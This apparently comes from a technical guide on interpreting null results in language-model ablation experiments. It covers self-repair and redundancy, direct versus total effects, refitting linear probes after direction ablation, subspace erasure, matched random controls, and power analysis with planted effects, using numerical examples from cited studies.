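The same null would work for a whole-layer ablation in a language model. The researcher computes the change that mean ablation would make at each token, shuffles that change across channels, and adds the result to the layer's normal output. If the score falls about as far as it did in the real ablation, the original drop shows only that the score can move. Shuffling is disruptive in networks where a few channels are much larger than the rest, so she should also run a sign-flipped version.

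Language-model experiments more often use other parts of the network, matched to the target, as the control. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates learned features and compares them with random features, added one by one until their combined contribution to the residual stream has about the same norm as the target's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) zeroes 1,000 selected weights and, as a control, 1,000 others. The two sets have the same number of weights from each weight matrix and from each of ten magnitude bands. These controls also remove whatever the random parts were computing, so they compare two losses of computation, whereas a scrambled change leaves the layer's own output in place.

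Giving a random direction the same length as the fitted one does not ensure that ablating it disturbs the network as much. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a fitted direction lowered the number of responses with the behaviour under study from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23. Both directions had length one, but an activation with 8,192 numbers per token usually has only about 1% of its length along a random direction. The random ablation did change the text, but it was probably a much smaller disturbance than the fitted one.

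The spread of damage across random sets may not stabilize even after many draws. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares neurons linked to 16 concepts with random sets of the same size, and finds that a few random sets do extreme damage because they happen to include crucial neurons. The spread kept growing as the experimenters drew more sets, so they reported each effect as a difference in nats from the average random set, without dividing by the spread. By the end of training, the neurons for eight of the 16 concepts did more damage than any of the 320 random sets drawn for that concept.

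## When the intervention works but the network compensates

A researcher can ablate the right component, use a sensitive metric, and still get a null result even though the component contributes to the behavior being studied. One cause is redundancy, where another component already carries the same information. The other is self-repair, where later components change their output after the ablation and make up for some or all of the loss.

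Suppose head A marks the word "Spain" as a country, and a later layer uses that mark to name the capital. With redundancy, head B always makes the same mark, so the later layer still gets it when A is ablated, and B's behavior doesn't change. With self-repair, B makes the mark only when A's is missing. Ablating both heads lowers the score in either case, so it can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair, but comparing B's output with and without A can.

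Ablating a whole layer removes any redundancy within that layer, but not a copy in another layer. For example, it would remove the redundancy among the four first-layer heads whose separate effects added up to only about half of their joint effect.

Redundancy is easier to suggest than to demonstrate. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the Pythia language models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They then disabled attention in heads that attended strongly to the clarifying word, two in the model with 14 million parameters and six in the model with 410 million. The share of variance explained was lower than when they disabled other heads in the same layers, by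 about 0.03 in the small model and 0.001 in the larger one. In the larger model's best layer, they found no systematic difference.

Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function, since it has 16 times as many. That is plausible, but they did not ablate the supposed backups along with the six heads. Self-repair or a poor choice of heads could also explain the result. They chose the six because those heads attended to the clue across several kinds of sentence, and they acknowledge that other heads may matter more for the kind they tested.

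### Direct and total effects

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, which is the change in the model's output when downstream components can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its normal output.

In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, meaning its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. If the researcher ablates the head and freezes everything else, the logit falls by 2.0. If she lets the rest of the network respond, later components add back 1.4, and she measures a loss of only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

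$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$$

Suppose the right answer normally leads its closest rival by 1.5 logits, and the rival's logit stays the same. The right answer would have fallen 0.5 behind without the recovery, but with it still leads by 0.9, so accuracy doesn't change.

The researcher can calculate the direct effect without running a frozen copy of the network, because the final residual stream is a sum of every component's output. The model divides this sum by a number σ that measures its overall size, then multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. McGrath and colleagues hold σ at its normal value. If the ablation replaces the output *a* with *ã*, the direct effect on one token's logit is then

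$$\text{DE} = \frac{(\tilde{a} - a) \cdot w}{\sigma}$$

where *w* is the set of weights that turns the residual stream into that token's logit.

A network can use a component whose direct effect is near zero. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because later layers use their output. A component acting on an earlier token has no direct effect on the final prediction, since its information can reach that prediction only through an attention block.

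A large direct effect can also be misleading. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple patterns that give a total effect of zero. In the first, which they call erasure, a later component always cancels what the earlier one adds. In the second, a later component compensates only after the earlier one is ablated.

| Pattern | Run | Earlier component adds | Later component adds | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
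| Erasure | Normal | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair | Ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The earlier component has the same direct effect in both patterns, but under erasure it has no net influence on the output, even in the normal run.

### The Hydra study and its follow-up

McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grows new heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP in turn by replacing its output at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

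They had expected the total loss to be at least as large as the direct loss, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total loss was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same proportion as in the invented example. On average, the recovery was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

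Researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

The Hydra study covered one model and one kind of prompt, and ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly even for a single head. On some tokens the network overcorrected, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

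Some of this repair doesn't involve any component changing its behaviour. Before calculating the logits, the model rescales the residual stream in a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If *S* is the normal scaling factor and *S*′ the factor after the ablation, a head with nothing after it but this step has the effect

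$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the direct loss is 0.5, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and increases the direct loss to 0.51, so the measured loss is 0.21, less than half the direct loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

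Rushing and Nanda attribute some of the self-repair to LayerNorm. They put its contribution at around 30%, but their paper gives this both as a share of the ablated head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair, and they treat it as a rough indication. They trace part of the remaining repair to a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's effect and do so less once the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though the neuron responsible varied between prompts.

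### What later studies have revised

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one, because the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated signal in the normal run. On their dose scale, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal, a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

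$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

With made-up values of 0.2 for *own* and −0.8 for γ, the component contributes −0.6 in the normal run and 0.2 after the signal is ablated. A researcher who sees this increase of 0.8 may call it repair, although the component follows the same rule in both runs.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two others fairly well. But they had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the results don't show how common such opposition is in general. They also claim a linear response only for doses between −1 and 1, and a zero ablation can fall far outside that range.

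Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, compared with the earlier figure of around 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream as removing a head often does.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, account for the whole gap between direct and measured loss. Their models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Some heads retrieve the right name, and others, called copy-suppression heads, lower its score. The measured loss is

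$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where *D* is the direct loss from ablating retrieval heads, *R* is the reduction in suppression, *B* is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and *N* is the effect of rescaling. With ten retrieval heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits, of which *R* supplied 0.32, *B* 0.51, and *N* the remaining 0.14.

The release of existing opposition therefore explains only a third of the repair here. The value of *B* may include the effects of opposing components that Gupta and colleagues did not identify, or of heads that replace the lost function, and a net total can't separate the two.

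They also compared Pythia models of different sizes at the same direct loss, estimating the values between neighbouring ablation settings.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Copy suppression in the normal run | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the smaller model, ablating the heads slightly improved the answer, even though they had been contributing half a logit in its favour. The total effect alone would suggest that these heads do nothing useful.

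Larger models repaired less in this study, whereas Rivière and Trott found a weaker ablation effect in their larger model. The two results are compatible because the studies compared models differently. Gupta and colleagues matched the direct loss before comparing models, while Rivière and Trott disabled a handful of heads in each, and a handful may contribute proportionally less in a model with more heads. Neither result justifies a general rule about how model size affects null results.

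### When the layer check fails

The Hydra study ablated whole attention layers, the same kind of intervention as the positive control. The network can therefore compensate for the positive control too, so a failed layer check does not prove that the code is broken. If the ablation changed the logits but not the score, compensation is one possible cause.

The researcher can start by measuring the component's direct effect, using its output in the ablated run. The normal run alone can show how much the intact component contributes, but not whether the hook removed that contribution. If the contribution is large and ablation causes no measured drop in performance, either self-repair or a hook that never ran could explain the result.

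She can then compare every layer's contribution in the two runs. Layers before the target should contribute exactly the same amount in both, because the ablation can't affect them. If one of their contributions changes, the hook is in the wrong place. The target's contribution should be zero under zero ablation, or close to zero on average under resampling. If later layers contribute more to the answer after the ablation, or oppose it less, she has evidence of compensation.

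| Target layer's direct loss | Contributions of later layers | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with identical logits | Identical | The edit never reached the output |
| Large | Rise by about as much | Self-repair, or erasure that has stopped |
| Large | Barely change | Rescaling made up the loss, or the metric is too coarse |
| Near zero | Some rise and others fall | Later layers use the target's output, but their changes cancel out |
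| Near zero | Barely change | The layer does little here, or another layer carries the same information |

A stronger test is to stop the later components from responding. Gupta and colleagues hold selected heads at their normal output at the answer position while the rest of the network runs. As a control, they do the same to heads that had barely responded. They report that the selected heads' responses protected the answer at every model size. If a layer ablation has no effect until the researcher freezes the later heads, she can conclude that the ablation worked and that those heads were compensating for it.

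Another option is to ablate several layers together, starting with the target and any later layers whose contributions rose. Kousar and Zia found much larger effects when they removed all of MambaVision's blocks of one type. If the layers are redundant, however, later layers may not change, leaving no hint about which one holds the other copy, and a 28-layer model has 378 possible pairs. Removing more layers also does more general damage, so the researcher needs random sets of layers or a size-matched null for comparison.

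If she tries the same call on another layer, she should choose one known to matter for the task. If she doesn't know of one, an early layer is a reasonable choice, given the large total effects the Hydra study found there.

Compensation usually shrinks an effect without removing it, so a researcher who uses a log-probability metric and enough prompts may well find the remaining loss. Rushing and Nanda also point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair often won't change which ones look important. It is more likely to affect borderline cases. However, the 410M result shows that repair can be complete on a narrow task.

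### How Laya reads option names

Deneb-Vritra, a recent preprint by Khan and colleagues on the model Laya, describes a case in which every single-layer ablation looks weak. When they moved names onto the wrong descriptions, Laya followed the names 66.9% of the time, a behavior they call the name shortcut. They ablated all the heads in each of Laya's 28 layers in turn, and the largest drop came from ablating layer 12's heads, which lowered the rate to 54.7%.

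If the researcher required the score to fall at least halfway to zero, every layer would fail. But the ablation code could change the rate. On 160 questions from categories not used to choose the heads, ablating the 40 heads with the largest individual effects lowered the rate from 75.0% to 40.6%, while ablating 40 random heads left it at 70.0% on average. The 40 strongest heads were spread over several layers, so no single-layer ablation could have removed them all. Ablating them also lowered accuracy with the original names from 90.3% to 74.7%, so they do more than read names.

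The effect was spread over many heads. Ablating any one head lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points, measured on only 80 questions. Khan and colleagues ranked the heads by how much ablating each one reduced the lead of the option with the right name over the one with the right description. The top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed positive effect, and the top twenty for 44%. These percentages describe how widely the individual effects are spread, but they aren't shares of the shortcut itself.

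A more selective intervention worked far better. Laya calculates each option's score at a marker token just before the option. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name, but the heads could still attend to everything else.

| Intervention | Name-shortcut rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% |
| Ablate all 16 heads in layer 12 | 54.7% |
| Block name reading in layer 16 | 25.7% |
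| Block name reading in layers 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| Block name reading in all 28 layers | 3.8% |

Blocking layers 14 to 17 left accuracy with the original names at 90.0%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question or to other options in the same layers did not lower the shortcut rate by more than a few points, so the large drop isn't a general effect of blocking attention.

Khan and colleagues blocked attention, rather than ablating whole layers, and found that no single layer reproduces the full effect of the four-layer window. They conclude that several layers read the name redundantly. However, the layers contribute very unequally, since layer 16 alone accounts for about four fifths of the window's effect.

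Another experiment shows how later layers can undo an earlier intervention. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' activations from a run with the original names into a run with the names moved. Copying them before layer 13 restored less than 5% of the right option's lead, because the markers read the moved names again in later layers. By layer 16, copying them restored 90% on the questions used to select components and 70% on the others. This supports redundancy, but self-repair may also play a part. Testing for self-repair would require measuring whether later heads read the name more strongly when earlier ones can't.

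### Not necessary on its own, or not used

The layer ablations support the claim that no single layer's heads are necessary for most of Laya's name shortcut, but not the claim that a given layer is unused. Layer 16 looks unimportant when all its heads are ablated, although blocking its name reading has a large effect.

Khan and colleagues trained a second version of Laya on examples with changed names, including names moved onto other descriptions, and its shortcut rate was only 11.2%. This version still reads names, although blocking name reading in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate only slightly, to 4.7%. When they instead blocked the markers from reading descriptions in those layers, the rate rose to 55.9%, because the descriptions no longer outweighed the names.

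A joint ablation can't show whether the unablated model uses a component. If ablating heads A and B together lowers the score but ablating either one alone does not, A can do the job when B is missing. But A may be a backup that contributes nothing in the unablated run. To claim that A is used, the researcher also needs evidence from that run, such as a direct effect that later components don't cancel. If she has only the null result from ablating A, she can say that the model didn't need A for this task while the rest of the network was intact.

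## Controls closer to the component than a whole layer

Researchers often test something smaller than an attention head, such as one direction in the residual stream or one learned feature. If ablating a direction has no effect, ablating a whole layer does little to explain why, partly because it disturbs the network far more. Projecting a random direction out of an activation of 768 numbers removes on average 1/768 of the activation's squared length, so the change is about 3.6% as long as the activation. A direction chosen for a purpose usually accounts for a larger share, but a score that falls when a whole layer is removed could still stay the same when only that direction is removed.

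Removing one direction from a layer's output can have a larger effect than zeroing the whole layer. Suppose a layer writes (3, 0), and later layers ignore the first number and double the second. The result is 0, whether or not the researcher zeroes the layer. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5), which changes the result to −3.

A narrow edit may also fail to remove the information it targets. Zeroing every head in a layer removes all of those heads' output, but if a researcher projects out one direction that represents the country in a sentence, other directions may still carry the same information. She therefore needs to know whether the information is gone, whether losing it could change the model's output, and how often her test would detect that change.

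### Refitting the probe

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a variable from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, and the weights define a direction. Researchers commonly project that direction out of the activation while the model runs and measure how much its task performance drops. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

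Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the ablation usually fails to remove the variable. Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five kinds, including transformers and Mamba models, on three tasks. In the parity task, the network tracks whether the string so far contains an odd or even number of ones. In the bracket task, it tracks how many brackets are open. The third task involves permutations of three objects.

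After ablating a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations from the same layer. Both probes had an accuracy of 1.000 in the first layer of the transformers trained on brackets. In the last layer of the Mamba models trained on parity, accuracy was 0.987 with the old probe and 0.988 with the new one. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of 60 trained networks. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed every direction that a probe used, which was ten directions for the bracket task's 11 possible depths.

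Jiang explains this with an activation of two numbers, both equal to a variable *y*, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*). Let *y* be 1 or −1, and suppose the probe reads only the first number, so its direction is *w* = (1, 0). Projecting that direction out gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w = (y, y) - y\,(1, 0) = (0, y)$$

The old probe now always outputs zero, but a new probe can read *y* from the second number without error. The effect on the model depends on which number its later layers use. The last row of the table extends Jiang's example.

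| What later layers read | Task accuracy after the ablation | New probe's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first number | Falls to chance | Perfect |
| The second number | Unchanged | Perfect |
| The sum of both | Unchanged, with a signal half as strong | Perfect |

A large drop shows that the model depends on the first number, but neither a large drop nor a null result shows what would happen if *y* were unavailable.

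The example is a little too simple to explain what happens in trained networks. Jiang's probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. Such a probe would spread its weight equally over the two numbers, so ablating its direction would remove *y* completely. In a real activation, some traces of a variable are noisier than others. A probe relies most on the clean ones, so its direction probably misses much of the information in the noisier ones.

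Refitting means training one more probe, which takes little compute. The researcher must train it on the same activations that she edits, and two mistakes can cause a mismatch without raising an error. A Mamba block returns its output in two parts, and a researcher who stores only the part labelled as the residual gets the activation from one block earlier. This differs from the right activation by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. For Pythia models, the usual way of saving activations applies a normalisation step to the last activation but not to the earlier ones.

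Even if the new probe fails, later layers may recompute the variable from what remains. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* projects its direction out at three points in every layer so that the model can't write to it again, but any copy of the variable along another direction remains.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

If removing one direction is not enough, the researcher can use iterative nullspace projection. She trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. She then runs the model with all of those directions removed. Elazar and colleagues combined this method with a measurement of model behaviour in 2021. Jiang adds a comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen directions.

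Jiang reports the damage as a relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after erasure}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

A model that falls from 98% to 64% on a task where guessing gets 50% has a relative drop of 0.71. These are some of Jiang's averages over four training runs:

| Model | Task | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspace |
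| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-layer transformer | Parity | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Four-layer Mamba-2 | Parity | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Four-layer Mamba | Parity | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Four-layer transformer | Brackets | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 140 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | Parity | 255 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
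| Pythia-160M | Brackets | 256 | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |

Jiang further trained two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on each task. On parity, ablating a single probe direction reduced relative accuracy by at most 3.6% for Pythia and 0.02% for Mamba. Erasing the subspace reduced it by 71% and 89%, respectively. A researcher who ablated only one direction would have concluded that neither model relied much on a variable that both apparently need.

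The contrast is less certain in the four-layer networks. The main text reports single-direction drops of 0 to 4.9% on parity, but an appendix reports drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer in what appears to be the same test.

The erasure was also incomplete in most of the pretrained models. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the drops in the pretrained models as lower bounds. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

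The random subspaces show why a control must match the dimension of the ablated subspace. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions from the four-layer transformer's 128 reduced its relative accuracy by more than half, so the 0.932 in the table is weak evidence by itself. The comparison is much clearer with 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.829 and removing random ones reduced it by 0.038.

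However, the random subspace matches the probe's subspace only in its number of directions. Removing it may disturb the model much less, so some of the 71% and 89% could be general damage. Jiang found that most single probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as random ones, and therefore added random controls for single directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction. These controls caused a loss of at most 0.4%.

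In one of the four-layer Mamba networks, removing 23 directions from the last layer brought a new probe down to 0.514 on parity, where chance is 0.5, and the network still solved the task as well as before. This null result is not good evidence that the network didn't need the variable in that layer, because only a normalisation step and the output head come after it, and the head had to get the answer from somewhere. Either the answer survived in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the erasure worked differently in the running network. It would be worth finding out which before using this case as an example of an unnecessary variable.

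Linear probes can miss information that later layers can use. Suppose an activation contains two independent signs, *a* and *b*, and the variable is their product. No linear probe can read the product from the two signs, but a later MLP can compute it. Jiang found that a small nonlinear probe did at most 0.75 percentage points better than a linear one at the main layers. That comparison used intact activations, so it doesn't rule out nonlinear information remaining after the erasure. If the erasure does have an effect, this shows that the model depends on the removed directions, but not that the computation takes place there.

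### A direction that hardly varies

The 0.02% drop in pretrained Mamba-130M is also hard to interpret because the ablated direction carried about as much variance as a random direction, and never more than 2.4 times as much. Removing it barely changed the activations, so a null result was almost inevitable whether or not the model used parity.

Such a direction can come from the way researchers usually train probes. They first divide each number in the activation by its standard deviation, so that large numbers don't dominate. To ablate the direction in the original activations, they then have to divide each of the probe's weights by the same standard deviation:

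$$w_{\text{original},\,i} = \frac{w_{\text{scaled},\,i}}{\sigma_i}$$

Dividing each probe weight by the standard deviation of its number gives a large weight to numbers that hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives them weights of 1 and 0.2. The converted weights are 0.1 and 2, so the direction points almost entirely along the second number. The variance along this direction is about half a percent of the average for a random direction.

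Jiang does not interpret a single-direction result if the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random direction. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, but the variance is easy to calculate, and researchers should report it with any null result for a direction.

The choice of layer also matters, because the layer where a probe does best may not be the one where ablation does the most damage. The two layers differed in all three pretrained models that Jiang tested on brackets. In Mamba-130M, a probe read bracket depth best in the last layer, with 99.0% accuracy, but ablating its direction there reduced performance by only 0.67%. The same kind of ablation four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

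### Removing an answer that the model gives

Refitting a probe shows whether a variable can still be decoded, but not whether removing a single direction can change the model's output. To test that, researchers can remove a direction that the output clearly depends on.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied how Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, responds to prompts that contain a falsehood, such as a question about the population of London that calls it the capital of France. In 25 cases the model went along with the falsehood although its later layers still contained a readable trace of the true answer. They computed the direction in which a small change to the activation would most raise the score of the false answer's token, and projected it out at every token in layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32. The model then gave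 the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Projecting out a random direction instead corrected none.

To check the method, they took 116 prompts that the model already answered correctly and removed the direction of the true answer's token instead.

| Direction removed | True answer present before | True answer present after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer's token | 116 of 116 | 17 of 116 |
| Random | 116 of 116 | 113 of 116 |

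After the ablation, the model still wrote recognisable sentences, so the ablation had not simply broken its ability to write. But when asked about the Mona Lisa, it attributed the painting to an artist named "Italian painter" instead of giving the artist's actual name.

This control is much closer to the main experiment than a whole-layer ablation, because it also removes one direction out of 4,096, in the same layers and at every token. Its success rules out a hook that never runs and shows that removing a single direction can change the measured output. But the test is easy to pass. Davide and Collovà chose the direction for its effect on the token's score, so removing it should suppress the token if the code works at all. The drop from 116 to 17 doesn't show that they could have detected a direction with a slight influence.

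Their paper also contains a null result that this check doesn't validate. They trained a linear probe to distinguish true premises from false ones. It reached 77% accuracy in layer 10, but only about 61% in layers 19 to 29. Ablating the probe's direction in those layers restored none of the 25 correct answers. They conclude that a model can represent a variable without using it to control what it writes.

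The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Without a refitted probe, we can't tell whether the distinction survived the ablation. The edit changed only 3 of the 25 outputs, compared with 7 for a random direction, so it may have removed very little. The check with the answer's token shows that the code can remove a token's direction, but it doesn't show that this probe's direction contained what the model uses to separate true from false.

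### How often the test detects an effect

One successful control leaves open how often the test would miss a real effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tries to measure this. Its experimenters selected 600 learned features in Pythia models, each of which tended to be active just before a particular token. They ablated each feature and compared the damage to predictions of its token, Δ*L*ₜ, with the damage to other predictions, Δ*L*ₒ:

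$$S = \frac{\Delta L_t - \Delta L_o}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A feature passed if *S* was above 1.96 and predictions of its token got worse. Of the 405 features that the experimenters could test and match with controls, 45% passed. The controls were features from the same layer with similar activity but different tokens, and only 0.5% of them passed. So features unrelated to the token rarely pass the test.

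That leaves 55% of the features with a null result. Some may have no specific effect on their token, and the test may have missed the effect of others. To find out how sensitive the test was, the experimenters also applied it after ablating the gradient of the token's logit, the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise that logit fastest.

| Model and layer | Learned features that passed | Gradient directions that passed | Gradient directions that hurt other predictions more |
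| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |

The last row's direction failed as a positive control because ablating the gradient direction mostly did more harm to other predictions. The row therefore doesn't show that the test misses 93% of real effects. The same test passed 42% of the learned features in that layer and only 2% of their matched controls, which would be very surprising if it were that insensitive.

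A pass rate can be low because the control never produced the intended effect (an invalid control) or because the test missed it (an insensitive test). The researcher therefore needs other evidence that the control worked, such as a fall in the token's logit. The experimenters used *S* to judge both the control and the test, so their detection rates are probably too high.

A gradient direction can easily have the wrong effect when a researcher projects it out. If *g* is the gradient and *ĝ* is the same direction with length one, the logit changes by approximately

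$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -(h \cdot \hat{g})\,\|g\|$$

Suppose the gradient has length 0.5. The ablation lowers the logit by 1 if the activation extends 2 units along *ĝ*, but raises it by 1 if the activation extends 2 units the other way. Even when the logit falls, the ablation may do more harm elsewhere. Subtracting a small fixed amount of *ĝ* would lower the logit more reliably, but that is steering, so it would be a less exact control for an ablation.

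If the control is valid, the researcher can use its detection rate to correct the pass rate. Let *s* be the share of features that passed, *d* the share of real effects that the test detects, and *f* the share of irrelevant features that pass anyway. The estimated share of features with a real effect is then

$$p = \frac{s - f}{d - f}$$

In the two Pythia-160M settings together, 40% of features passed the test, as did 90% of gradient directions and none of the matched controls. The estimated share of features that have an effect is therefore 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%, so missed detections would explain only a small part of the null results in that model. This estimate assumes that the effects of learned features are as easy to detect as those of gradient directions. If they are smaller, which is likely, the true share is higher.

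The same correction doesn't work for the overall rate of 45%, because half of the settings behind it have no valid detection rate. Using the 7% from Pythia-410M would imply that about 800% of the features had an effect. The 45% is best read as the share of features that passed this test, and it doesn't show that the other 55% are irrelevant.

A second intervention supports that reading. When the experimenters activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% of the 405 had the expected effect on their token, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. This suggests that many of the features that failed can influence their token, although the experiment had no matched controls, and adding a feature does not show that the model normally uses it.

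### Planted effects

Researchers can choose the size of a planted effect, whereas the effect size of a gradient direction depends on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Sample-by-Sample Scale Distortion in RNA Sequencing Data* (2026) describes a simple version of planting an effect. Researchers split off a random group of patients, who should differ from the rest only by chance, and add a constant to the measured activity of certain genes in that group. The share of these genes that a statistical test finds is the test's detection rate for an effect of that size.

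*Telling coordination from coincidence* (2026) uses simulation to judge a null result from neuroscience. In recordings from 21 sessions, silencing an area of the midbrain did not detectably change a measure of coordination among neurons in the motor cortex. The paper simulated a network with a shared input of about the size expected in the experiment, then removed that input. The test detected the removal 74% of the time with 40 silenced trials per session, and every time with 80 or more. The original recordings had marginal power to detect so small an effect, and the paper calls the null result inconclusive under a rule fixed in advance.

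A researcher can do something similar with the per-prompt results of an ablation. She ablates random components of the same kind, subtracts their average effect, adds a fixed loss to every prompt, and runs her usual test on many random samples of prompts. If, for example, the effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across prompts, then with 100 prompts she would detect an added loss of 0.1 nats about 91% of the time, but a loss of 0.03 nats only 17% of the time. She would need nearly 800 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller loss. Effects that small are not unusual, since randomly chosen heads in Huang's copying experiment had an average effect of 0.029 nats.

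*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail without warning, reports this kind of calculation for its own null results. In its main set of control experiments, each comparison used 114 pairs of runs, and the differences were at most 2.63 percentage points. In simulations, the test reached an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the true difference was 17 to 19 points. These experiments therefore make a very large effect unlikely but provide little evidence about whether there is an effect of five points.

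Adding a loss to the scores tests only the statistics. The hook could be broken and the planted effect would look the same. To plant a small effect in the network itself, the researcher can weaken an ablation that she knows to work:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here *v* has length one. Setting λ = 1 gives the full ablation, while λ = 0.1 removes only a tenth of the activation's component along *v*. Testing a series of small values on the true answer's token in Minerva-7B would show how weak an influence the experiment could still detect. She would need to measure the token's log-probability, since the written answer might not change until λ was quite large.

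### Dose-response curves

Repeating an intervention at several strengths also helps with the direction under study. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) calls the unaltered model dose 0 and the normal intervention dose 1, and uses negative doses to reverse the edit. (On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, 1 is the unaltered signal.) It calculates the rank correlation between dose and effect, which is high if larger doses consistently have larger effects, even if the relationship isn't linear.

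For a null result, the range of doses matters most. If the curve stays flat up to a dose that visibly damages the text, the researcher can rule out that the steering vector was too short, which she can't do after testing only small doses. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steered models to agree less with users' mistaken views, directions for critical personas had a clearly larger effect than random directions at a coefficient of 1,000 in a Gemma model, and the gap was largest at 2,000. In a Qwen model, some settings had already degraded at 500. The effects of random directions also varied with the coefficient, so a random control at one dose can't serve for all of them.

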